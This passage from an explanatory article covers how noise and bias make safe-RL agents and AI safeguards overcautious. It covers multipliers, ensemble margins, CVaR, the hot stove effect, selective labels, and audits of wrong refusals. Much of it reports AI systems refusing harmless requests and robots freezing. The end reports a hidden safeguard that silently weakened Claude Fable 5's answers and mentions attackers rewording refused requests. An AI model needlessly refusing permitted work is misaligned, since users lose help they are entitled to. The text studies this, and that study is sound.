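Noisy readings do not necessarily make the agent more cautious on average. As long as λ stays above zero, its rises and falls must roughly cancel over a long run, so the average cost settles at the limit. When λ often reaches zero, however, noise can raise the average penalty, because the rule cuts off downward errors but not upward ones. For example, suppose a robot has a true average cost of 9, which is within its limit. If its close encounters are independent, the count on a single trip has a standard deviation of about 3, and the average over nine trips has one of about 1. With exact readings,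 λ would fall to zero and stay there. If the robot's behaviour stayed the same, λ would average about 0.15 with readings from single trips and about 0.006 with readings averaged over nine trips.

Choosing the exact best multiplier at each update would not help. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed policy, this multiplier is zero when the average cost is below the limit and jumps to its maximum when the cost is above it. If the true cost is 9.5 and the readings have a standard deviation of 1, the robot would receive the maximum penalty after 31% of updates. Their method adds a term so that a small change in the cost readings causes only a small change in the multiplier. As a deliberate safety margin, it can also start to penalise the agent before the average cost reaches the limit. On HASARD, a set of vision-based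 tasks, their agent earned more reward than a human baseline in six of 18 settings while keeping its average cost within the limit.

Engineers have also borrowed from control theory. The PID Lagrangian method of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel responds to the current size and trend of the violation as well as its history. Estimating the trend means subtracting one noisy reading from another, which increases the standard deviation of the error by about 41% if the errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues note that the method often does no better than the simple rule. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports smaller swings in simulation with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

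A single multiplier also applies the same penalty everywhere, so an agent may be too careful in safe areas and not careful enough in dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues instead train a network that gives each state its own multiplier. This network can wrongly penalise safe states that resemble nearby hazards. To make training more stable, they add a penalty that responds to violations immediately, and they compute a target for each multiplier instead of adjusting the network directly. In their tests, the agent was safer and earned more reward than agents trained with earlier methods.

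### A margin for uncertainty

Many methods protect against a critic's errors by adding a margin to its estimates. A common rule allows an action only if

mean estimate + k × standard deviation ≤ limit

The standard deviation measures how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose k is 2 and the limit is 10. If the critic correctly estimates an action's cost at 8, the rule allows the action only if the standard deviation is 1 or less. At a standard deviation of 2, the rule allows only actions with an estimated cost of 6 or less. If the standard deviation is above 5, the rule excludes even an action with an estimated cost of zero. The rule therefore becomes more cautious as the estimates become more variable, even if they are right on average.

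If errors are normally distributed and the standard deviation is accurate, setting k to 2 excludes any action with more than about a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit. By Elkan's rule, this is the right policy for an owner who considers exceeding the limit about 43 times as bad as needlessly avoiding an action.

The standard deviation usually comes from an ensemble, a group of critics that start from different random values and learn the same task. Suppose five critics estimate an action's cost at 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The mean is 8, the standard deviation is 0.63 and the upper estimate is 9.3, so the agent is allowed to take the action. If the estimates are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the mean is still 8 but the upper estimate is 10.8, so the action is not allowed.

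Adding more critics makes the mean steadier but doesn't shrink this margin, because the rule uses the spread between critics, not the uncertainty of their average. More data can shrink it by bringing the critics' estimates closer together. The spread also doesn't reflect errors that all the critics share. If all five estimate a cost of 5 for an action whose true cost is 12, the spread is zero and the rule allows the action.

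*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble margin for agents that learn only from recorded data and so can't check an estimate by trying the action. The margin makes the agent safer but leaves fewer policies to choose from. Each cell in the table shows reward and then cost for simulated robots with a speed limit. A reward of 0 matches the worst recorded run, and a reward of 1 matches the best. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

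| Robot | BCQ-Lag (adjustable multiplier) | CPQ (pessimistic cost estimates) | New method (ensemble margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 / 8.40 | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.06 / 63.94 | 0.71 / 14.70 | 0.86 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.81 / 14.92 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| Walker | 0.80 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.30 |

CPQ assigns high costs to actions unlike those in the data. With CPQ, the ant incurred no cost but earned less reward than the worst recorded run, and the walker earned almost no reward. The half-cheetah still incurred nearly 15 times the cost limit, so this pessimism did not guarantee safety. The new method stayed within the limit on all four robots and earned more reward than CPQ on each. It also keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the ensemble.

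### Limits on the worst outcomes

An average can hide rare disasters. Suppose one of the delivery robot's routes has a cost of 8 on every trip, while another has a cost of 5 on 90% of trips and 35 on the other 10%. Both average 8. Some owners therefore limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst outcomes. For the worst 10% of trips, the CVaR is 8 on the steady route and 35 on the risky one, so a limit of 10 rules out the risky route.

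The robot would be this cautious even if it knew every probability exactly, so the caution comes from the owner's attitude to risk, but noise can add to it. Suppose the costs of a third route follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. Its CVaR for the worst 10% is 9.75, which is within the limit. If errors in the critic add independent noise with the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the predicted costs rises to 1.41 and their CVaR to 10.5, so the robot rejects a route that meets the owner's standard. Tails are also harder to estimate than averages, because only ten of every 100 recorded trips fall in the worst 10%.

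Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that tail limits could be much too strict. In their tasks, an agent must reach a goal and avoid unsafe areas while minimizing costs such as energy use. CPPO, which limits the CVaR of total cost, and Sauté, another strict method, were sometimes so conservative that they hardly ever reached the goal. Limits on the average cost worked substantially better.

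Pan and colleagues attribute this to the type of cost, not to noise. They explain that strict limits work well when only a few dangerous states have a cost, but badly when every step has one, as with energy. The choice of limit probably mattered too. They set the rival methods' limit at the average cost of their own method, which performed best. A CVaR limit at that value requires an agent's worst runs to cost no more, on average, than a typical run of that method.

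The same study found a bias that produces caution even without noise. The researchers derived a lower bound on the probability that an agent reaches its goal safely. Discounting shrinks this bound with every step the agent needs. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the goal is 100 steps away, an agent that is certain to succeed gets a bound of 0.99^100, or 37%. Most of their experiments required a probability of 50%, so this agent would appear to fail the requirement. More data would not correct the error, because it comes from the formula.

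Pan and colleagues therefore divide the bound by an estimate of the discounting effect learned from successful runs. In a simple grid game, this brought the estimates closer to the true probabilities. In other tasks, it lowered the agents' costs, and they still usually reached the goal. The correction makes the agent less cautious, but the corrected figure is no longer a guaranteed bound.

Their complete method reached the goal in 78% of runs on one navigation task and 89% on a simulated aircraft task. With the same amount of training, an earlier method designed for such problems reached it in 62% and 74%. For a hopping robot with random errors in its movements, setting the required probability of success between 0.1 and 0.7 gave high success at moderate cost. Values from 0.8 to 1 greatly increased the cost but brought little more success.

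### Why noise can make agents reckless

Estimation error has the opposite effect when an agent searches for the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 8, and the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the ten averages 6.5, so the agent tends to pick an action whose cost the critic has underestimated. With 100 actions, the lowest estimate averages 5.5.

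Suppose the limit is 7, so all ten actions are unsafe. Each action has a 16% chance of appearing safe, and there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, but here extra actions increase the chance that noise makes an unsafe one appear safe.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even when every estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than estimated. Their remedy, like the earlier correction for noisy harm scores, pulls each estimate towards the average.

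In reinforcement learning, the error can also build up from step to step, because each target includes a later prediction. Suppose choosing the lowest estimate introduces an error of −0.1 at every step. With a γ of 0.99, the errors could add up to −9.9, which is nearly as large as a cost limit of 10. A real agent also considers reward and usually doesn't choose the action with the lowest estimated cost, but a penalty on predicted cost still favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

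In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' cost estimates in two standard methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with the average cost over 1,000 actual runs. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training, and the researchers identify this underestimation as a key reason agents break their limits.

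Their remedy, called MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states that the agent has recently visited. It adds an extra cost to states that resemble them:

target = cost of this step + β × extra cost + γ × Q(next state, next action)

The extra cost depends on the ten most similar unsafe states in the memory and is larger the closer they are, so the method adds caution mainly near known dangers. The weight β rises when the critic underestimates the costs in recent runs and falls when it overestimates them, which reduces the added caution. Gao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values under standard conditions, including unlimited visits to every state.

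Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks with simulated running robots, with a cost limit of 25. It exceeded the limit much less often than the other methods while earning similar or higher reward, and the bias in its critic approached zero. When they replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and a constant of 5 even led to more violations than a constant of 3. Making every state look more dangerous was therefore less effective than correcting the estimates near actual dangers. The costs in these tests contained no noise. They warn that real costs might be noisy, and that a single wrong reading could then place a safe state in the memory.

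### Bias and timidity in COX-Q

Underestimation is a particular problem for off-policy methods, which need less data because they learn from the actions of earlier policies. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, which uses five cost critics that each predict a range of possible costs instead of a single average. In tasks with frequent costs, COX-Q discards some of the lowest predictions to counter underestimation. Discarding too many slowed learning in tasks with rare costs, so there COX-Q keeps all the predictions and uses a cautious estimate based on conditional value at risk (CVaR).

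The tests included five navigation tasks in which simulated robots go to a goal, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. Each 400-step episode had a cost limit of 10. The critic predicts discounted cost, and on that scale the limit is only about 1, so an error of 0.5 in the critic's prediction equals half the limit.

COX-Q matched or exceeded the returns of the other off-policy methods, with a clear advantage on three of the harder tasks. Its costs ended below the limit in both training and testing. Li and colleagues compared the critics' predictions with the costs of recorded runs. The bias in COX-Q's predictions approached zero as training went on, while every other off-policy method was either too conservative or unstable. On-policy methods, which learn only from their current behaviour, also met the limit but had far lower returns.

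Early in training, COX-Q's critics underestimated cost too, and the agent exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is a bigger problem than how the agent explores. Remedies for underestimation can also make an agent too cautious. CAL, one of the other methods, was designed to update its networks 20 times per step. With rare costs of 0 or 1, this quickly made it too conservative, so Li and colleagues cut the updates to one per step.

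They also tested the methods in simulated traffic with a cost limit close to zero. The table shows the number of collisions and timeouts in 2,000 test runs. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Scenario | SACLag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: collisions / timeouts | 194 / 2 | 186 / 1 | 97 / 887 | 99 / 0 |
| Intersection: collisions / timeouts | 33 / 0 | 23 / 1 | 18 / 12 | 12 / 0 |
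| T-junction: collisions / timeouts | 55 / 0 | 36 / 17 | 28 / 86 | 21 / 5 |

When overtaking, ORAC and COX-Q had almost the same number of collisions, but ORAC timed out in 44% of runs, so its extra caution made it almost no safer. Li and colleagues gave both agents the same kind of critics, so noisier cost estimates probably don't explain the difference. The agents did explore differently. In dangerous situations, COX-Q looks for changes in behaviour that improve reward and reduce cost at the same time, while ORAC follows a weighted sum of the two, which can worsen one to improve the other. ORAC also had about twice as many unsafe events as COX-Q while collecting its overtaking data, even though it was overcautious after training. But Li and colleagues trained each method only once on these tasks, so chance may explain part of the gap.

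### Caution that shrinks with data

An agent that learns in the real world needs to be most careful at the start, when its estimates are worst. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, developed a method called SOOPER for this situation. Like Conformal Policy Control, it starts with a policy that is already known to be safe. It also learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, using an ensemble of networks, and adds a penalty for uncertainty to each step's cost:

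pessimistic cost = predicted cost + weight × model uncertainty

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the safe policy. If the total reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 10, a robot has incurred a cost of 4, and the model predicts another 4. If the uncertainty penalty is 3, the total is 11 and the robot switches to the safe policy. If more data later reduce the penalty to 1, the total is 9 and the robot can take the action.

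Small uncertainties can add up to a lot of caution. With a γ of 0.99, a penalty of 0.05 at every step adds up to 5, half of the limit. An agent that avoids uncertain actions also collects no data about them, so SOOPER adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states when it plans inside its model, where dangerous mistakes harm nobody.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within its limit in every episode and its average shortfall in reward tends to zero. As the model improves, the safe policy has to take over less often. The proof assumes that the first policy is safe and that the model's estimated uncertainty covers its true errors. The agent may take dangerous actions if this estimate is too low, and it stays cautious for longer than necessary if the estimate is too high.

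In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the safe policy under slightly wrong physics and then let SOOPER learn under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout and did at least as well as any other method that stayed within it. The researchers also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car stayed within the cost limit throughout training, and by the end it earned roughly twice the reward of the original policy.

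Some of the same researchers later criticised this kind of penalty. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that tightening limits to allow for uncertainty often makes agents excessively conservative. They instead sample several plausible models of the environment and require the policy to meet the limit in every one. As data rule out possibilities, the models become more alike and the requirement becomes easier to meet.

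This rule still makes the agent too cautious, because it judges each policy by the highest cost that any model predicts. Suppose a policy's predicted cost varies between models with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction averages 9.5 among ten models and 10.5 among 100. With a limit of 10, the agent would usually accept the policy after checking ten models and reject it after checking 100. An agent that instead chose the lowest of many noisy estimates would be reckless.

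However, removing the pessimism altogether made the method unsafe. When Vignola and colleagues applied the limit only to the average model, the agent exceeded it in both simulated pendulum swing-up tasks. The full method stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. On a real race car, a version that relied on the average estimate also had higher costs during training.

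### The freezing robot

A robot in a crowd may become so cautious that it stops moving. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem. The robot predicts where each pedestrian will go and looks for a path that avoids all of them. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks, until every path crosses an area where someone might be. The robot then stops or makes needless detours.

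Suppose a robot is planning to pass between two people who are walking side by side, 3 metres apart. Its centre must stay at least 0.6 metres from the centre of each person, plus a margin of two standard deviations for prediction error. Halfway between them, the robot is 1.5 metres from each, so it can pass if the standard deviation is at most 0.45 metres. If the standard deviation grows by 0.15 metres for every second of prediction, the robot will treat the gap as closed at any time more than three seconds ahead. If it needs five seconds to reach the gap, it will not set off, even though the gap may well be open by then.

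Updating the predictions as the robot moves helps, because the robot then doesn't have to predict as far ahead. Better predictions also help, but Trautman and Krause argued that they can't solve the problem in a dense crowd. If the two people are only 1 metre apart, the robot has no safe path between them, even if it knows exactly where they would walk if it weren't there. People get through such crowds because others make room for them.

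The robot wrongly treats pedestrians as moving obstacles that will not react to it, which is a bias rather than noise. Trautman and Krause instead predicted the paths of the robot and the pedestrians together, using interacting Gaussian processes. This method gives a combination of paths a low probability if people and robot come too close, and a higher one if each gives way a little. The robot then follows its own path from a likely combination.

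Now the robot can enter a gap that is still too narrow, because it expects the people to move aside. Safety then depends on a different estimate, that of how readily people will make way. If the robot overestimates this, for example because someone is looking at a phone, it may walk into them. It will still stop more often than it needs to if its estimate is too low.

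## Why wrongly avoided actions stay avoided

The robot that freezes in front of a crowd could learn how readily people make way only by moving towards them. While it stands still, it gathers no evidence against its mistaken prediction. Other cautious systems have the same problem. A system that wrongly judges an action safe will take it and may see the harm, so it can correct its estimate. But when it wrongly judges an action harmful, it avoids the action and never finds out that nothing bad would have happened. Noise that averages zero can therefore turn into a lasting bias towards caution.

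### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones, so a learner can seem afraid of risk without disliking it. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's description of a cat that sits down on a hot stove lid and never sits on one again, not even a cold one.

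Suppose an agent can choose among many harmless options. Each time it tries one, it gets a harm reading from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it drops the option for good if the reading is above 1. After trying each option once, it has dropped 16% of them. Their recorded readings average 1.5, and no later reading will correct this. Some other options are harmful, with readings that average 2. About 16% of these give a first reading below 1, but the agent keeps trying them and soon discovers its mistake.

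| Trials | Harmless options dropped after one high reading | Harmless options dropped because of a high average | Harmful options still in use after no high reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 19% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 82% | 20% | Almost none |

In the third column, the agent drops an option only when the average of all its readings so far is above 1. This limits the losses because the average soon becomes steady, but the agent still drops one harmless option in five, mostly after the first reading. With less noise, at a standard deviation of 0.5, the first reading would eliminate only 2.3% of harmless options.

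The agent could also wait for four readings before deciding. The average of four readings has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the agent would again drop only 2.3% of harmless options, but it would have to try every harmful option four times. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but makes learners more likely to persist with bad options.

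The bias remains even if the agent never gives up an option. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analysed a learner that takes two readings of an option, then ten more if their average is favourable but only one more if it is unfavourable. For a harmless option with the same noisy readings, this rule overestimates harm by 0.141 on average, and 58.7% of the final averages are too high. If the first two readings average −1, which makes the option look better than it is, ten more readings bring that figure to about −0.17 on average. If they average +1, the learner takes only one more reading, which brings the figure down to just 0.67 on average.

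If k is the number of first readings, h the larger number of extra readings, l the smaller number and s the standard deviation, then

bias = s × √k × (h − l) / (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h))

The bias is proportional to the noise, so a standard deviation of 5 raises it to 0.705. The bias disappears if the learner eventually takes enough readings of every option.

Better statistics only partly solve the problem. Denrell also considered Bayesian learners, who start with accurate beliefs about options in general and give less weight to small samples. Most of them still end up thinking that an option is worse than average (57.7% in one simulation). The learners' beliefs are nevertheless right on average, because the pessimists have fewer readings and so hold less extreme beliefs than the optimists.

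Feldman, in a thesis on how animals choose food, calculated how much time a learner spends underrating an option. Suppose good and bad experiences with the option are equally likely, and an agent chooses it 80% of the time when its most recent experience was good and 20% of the time when it was bad. A good opinion lasts 1.25 rounds on average before the agent tries the option again, and a bad one lasts five. The agent therefore chooses the option in only 32% of rounds, instead of 50%. If the agent had to try the option every second round, it would choose the option in 50% of the other rounds.

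Experiments on people have given mixed results. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students choose 400 times between a guaranteed 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points, without telling them the odds. The risky option was worth 3.2 points on average, but the students chose it only 48% of the time, and eight chose it less than 5% of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same options, participants chose the risky one 63% of the time. Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, found that the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk when the payoffs changed over time. The mathematics shows how the bias can arise, but its size depends on how a learner explores and remembers.

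Rich and Gureckis show in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that people can also develop a similar bias when they attend to only some features of the things they sort. A system that avoids every request containing "kill" would likewise get no feedback that could teach it to look at the rest of the request.

### Selective labels and retraining

Developers face the same asymmetry when they train a new model on the records of an old one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) formalised this asymmetry. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, for example, the records can show whether that person later committed a crime, but if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what would have happened.

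Medical researchers have long called a related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients receive the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists lending, hiring and social media moderation among other fields with selective labels.

The effect of retraining depends on how developers label the blocked items. Suppose 1,000 questions contain the word "kill" and ten of them are harmful. A classifier blocks 100 harmless questions and eight harmful ones. If the developers label everything it blocked as harmful, and later discover the two harmful questions it missed, their records will contain 110 harmful questions instead of ten. A new classifier trained on these labels will estimate that 11% of such questions are harmful, when the true figure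 is 1%. Its estimated odds of harm will be about 12 times too high, so it may block more harmless questions than the old one. The problem is also hard to see in the records, because every question the old classifier blocked is labeled harmful, which makes its precision appear to be 100% instead of 7%.

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes this process in fraud detection. Nobody verifies the transactions that a model blocks, and later models learn from its false positives as if they were fraud. The same could happen to an assistant if developers trained it on an older assistant's refusals without checking them.

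If the developers instead discard the blocked questions, the new classifier may be less cautious than it should be. Only two of the remaining 892 questions are harmful, so it learns a harm rate of 0.2%. It also has no examples like the ones the old classifier blocked, so it must extrapolate from questions that looked safer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies systems whose decisions can change people's later behaviour. It proves that repeated retraining on accepted cases alone can end arbitrarily far from the solution that retraining on all cases would reach, even if the decisions do not affect behaviour.

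### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* studies how a learner can cope with such feedback. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains the name with the example of a packing plant where a learner looks at apples one by one and decides which to taste. The learner finds out whether an apple is good or rotten only by tasting it. For a system that blocks harmful actions, allowing an action corresponds to tasting an apple.

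Theorists call such a problem learnable if mistakes grow more slowly than the number of decisions, the standard that *Apple Tasting* (2023) uses. Suppose one of the learner's candidate rules is always right. With full feedback, the expected number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to the number of decisions. One-sided feedback adds a middle case, in which expected mistakes grow with the square root of the number of decisions. In that case, 100 times as many decisions lead to about ten times as many mistakes, so the error rate still falls towards zero.

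To learn well, the system has to allow some actions that it expects to be harmful. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses STAP, an algorithm from Helmbold and colleagues that randomly tries some of the items it would otherwise have avoided. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that the learner doesn't need to make random choices. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner can also choose which item to judge next, as a reviewer with a queue of requests might.

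These results give every mistake equal weight. They are reassuring for a spam filter, where an unwanted email does little harm, but less useful when one wrongly allowed action could do more damage than thousands of wrong refusals.

### Evidence of wrong refusals by assistants

The owner of an assistant has an advantage over a judge or a lender, because a person can often tell from the text of a request that it is harmless. For example, a person can tell that the question about the Python process is safe without answering it. The owner still has to find such questions among all the refusals, and the available signals are skewed. Feedback on allowed requests is also incomplete, because the owner may not see the harm a user does with an answer.

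Users appeal only if they know that a safeguard acted and think it worth complaining. In the earlier example, a system blocked 49 harmless and 18 harmful requests, so 73% of its refusals were wrong. Suppose that 5% of the users with harmless requests appeal and 1% of those with harmful requests do. Harmless requests then account for 93% of the appeals. If users with harmful requests are more persistent and the two rates are reversed, that share falls to 35%. The share of justified appeals is therefore a poor measure of the share of wrong refusals. Appeal figures also leave out users who give up or stop asking about a subject.

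Tracking rephrased requests identifies more of the users who were wrongly refused. If a programmer changes "kill" to "stop" and gets an answer, the first refusal was probably a mistake. But attackers also reword refused requests until one gets through, so an owner who treats every successful rewording as proof of a wrong refusal will teach the system to accept attacks. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, 2023) analyses decisions in which people change their inputs to get a better result and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. Rewording can also hide an error, because the programmer leaves satisfied and the system continues to refuse the original question.

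By labeling flagged requests directly, human reviewers can break the loop in which blocked requests automatically count as harmful. But their labels are noisy, and reviewers who know that a classifier flagged a request may be more likely to judge it harmful. Reviewing flagged traffic also misses harmful requests that nobody flagged and refusals that the assistant writes itself, which made up about half of Claude Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's tests.

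### Audits, silent trials and corrections

A random audit avoids the skew in appeals because every refusal has the same chance of selection. If reviewers read 400 randomly chosen refusals, they can estimate the share that was wrong to within about five percentage points. The audit takes staff time and reduces users' privacy somewhat, but it doesn't release any harmful answers. Its main weakness is that it captures few refusals on rare subjects. If 1% of refusals concern programming, the sample will contain only about four of them, so the owner may need to sample some subjects more heavily.

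Some questions about a blocked action can be answered only by allowing it. Suppose the system in the example receives 100,000 requests and blocks 4,900 harmless and 1,800 harmful ones. If the owner audits the system by releasing a random 1% of the blocked requests, it will answer 49 more harmless requests and 18 more harmful ones. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the net loss equals about 850 wrong refusals. If the audit then helps the owner halve the number of wrong refusals without missing more harm, the improvement will make up for this loss within about 35,000 requests. If a miss is a million times as bad as a wrong refusal, making up for the loss will take more than 700 million requests.

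Limited exploration tests only where a mistake would do little damage. An owner could let through requests that score just above the threshold, or only those on subjects where the worst answer is merely rude. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model gives the user an answer and the owner some evidence, with less risk than using the strongest model. A reinforcement learning agent can explore inside a learned model, as SOOPER does. All these methods leave the most dangerous subjects largely unexplored.

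In a silent trial, a new classifier scores live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. Anthropic's month-long test of its latest Constitutional Classifiers used this method. The owner can see which requests the new classifier would block and have people check them. The trial requires extra computing, and the new classifier prevents no harm during that time. The trial also doesn't show how attackers would adapt to the new classifier's refusals. A silent trial works best for a classifier that is stricter than the current one, because the current system still answers the requests that the new one would block. If the new classifier is more lenient, the current system blocks the requests whose outcomes the owner wants to see.

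Statistical corrections can make better use of any data the owner has. If an audit releases 1% of blocked requests at random, each released request stands for 100. The 49 harmless requests in the example then give an estimate of 4,900 wrong refusals, with a standard error of about 700. Like the weighted conformal thresholds, this correction can't help with kinds of requests that are missing from the data, which here are the ones the system always blocks. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records include everything that influenced the decisions.

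Corrections are harder still when the training data omits information that reviewers used. If a reviewer released a request after looking at the user's history, and the data doesn't include that history, the released request is safer than others with the same text, and weighting can't remove the difference. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies this problem when several people make the decisions. Lenders often use "reject inference", which fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that reweight accepted cases or extrapolate from them. Extrapolation is least reliable for the requests that differ most from anything the system has allowed.

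Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction that uses differences between decision-makers instead. Suppose courts assign cases to judges at random, and the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. To test a model that would release only 80, researchers remove from those 90 the ten it rates most dangerous. They know what happened to the remaining 80 and can compare them with the 80 released by a stricter judge. An owner could do the same by randomly assigning traffic to a strict or a lenient threshold. The owner would learn nothing about requests that even the lenient threshold blocks.

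### When testing is too dangerous

Some actions are too dangerous to allow just to test whether blocking them was a mistake. No reduction in wrong refusals would justify answering a random sample of requests for help with a biological weapon. For such subjects, the owner has to learn about blocked requests without answering them.

Random audits by human reviewers meet this condition if the requests stay blocked, and so do silent trials if the existing safeguards stay on. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest another approach, filling in missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision. If several biologists independently agree that a blocked question about cell division is harmless, developers can add it to the training data as a harmless example. This works well against noise in individual judgements, but if the experts share a mistaken view, the label will be wrong.

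Developers can also have the assistant write an answer that only reviewers see. Reviewers can then check whether the answer contains dangerous information, but not what the user would have done with it. Experiments on people suggest that learning about a rejected option can help. Fujikawa notes that researchers control the hot stove effect by showing participants what that option would have paid.

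For a robot, the nearest equivalent is a simulation, where it can try a risky path without hurting anyone. The result depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. If they never step aside, the freezing robot will still wrongly conclude that it has no safe path through them.

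## False positives in deployed assistants

Companies that run AI assistants could publish audits of their refusals, but they mostly publish how often a safeguard acted, which counts mistakes together with correct decisions. Claude Fable 5 is a useful case because Anthropic changed the model's safeguards several times in 2026 and explained most of the changes.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and gave a small group of organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Classifiers checked Fable 5's traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic described the tuning as conservative and reported that the safeguards acted in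 fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The conservative tuning gave high recall, at least on simple attempts. In one outside partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful cybersecurity requests sent as single messages.

The 5% figure counts sessions with at least one fallback, including correct fallbacks, so it is not a false positive rate. If every session had 20 requests, the share of requests that fell back could range from 0.25%, with one fallback in each affected session, to 5%, with every request in those sessions falling back. Fallbacks were probably also spread unevenly across users, with biologists seeing them constantly and many others never seeing one.

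The figure also can't show how many fallbacks were mistakes. Anthropic had chosen to send most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so the classifier was working as intended when a student's question about cell division triggered a fallback, though a fallback on the question about the Python process would have been an error even under that policy.

A fallback does less harm to the user than a refusal. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that AI agents carry out on their own. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled without a fallback, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of all the tasks. If those rates are typical, falling back to Opus 4.8 lowers a user's chance of success by 7 percentage points, compared with 22.8 for a refusal. The harm from a false positive, C_FP in the cost rule, is then about 30% of what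 it would be with a refusal. When a miss is far worse than a false positive, the best cutoff falls in nearly the same proportion, for example from 0.1% to 0.03%. A company that uses fallbacks therefore has reason to flag more harmless requests than a company that refuses flagged requests.

Developers who used Fable 5 through its programming interface (API) did not get this benefit automatically. Their flagged requests were refused unless they had set up a retry on Opus 4.8. Without that retry, a classifier error could leave a user with no answer instead of a slightly worse one.

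### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Another safeguard gave users no notice. Anthropic limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models, such as requests for help with the systems that train them. Its methods included rewriting the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations or weights. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, and Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

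A news story from that time, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reports Anthropic's estimate that weakened answers would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Even a share this small can matter a great deal to the people affected. If those organisations produced 1% of all traffic, about 3% of their requests would have received a weakened answer.

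Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and made the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the company's explanation that it had hidden the safeguard to release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic said a visible safeguard would have taken longer to make strong enough because people can probe it, and that a hidden one can be aimed at a narrower set of requests.

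This argument is consistent with the earlier calculation in which protecting against ten rewordings raised the false positive rate from 4.7% to 18%. Someone who never learns which attempts failed gains less from trying again, so the owner can keep the threshold higher and flag fewer harmless requests.

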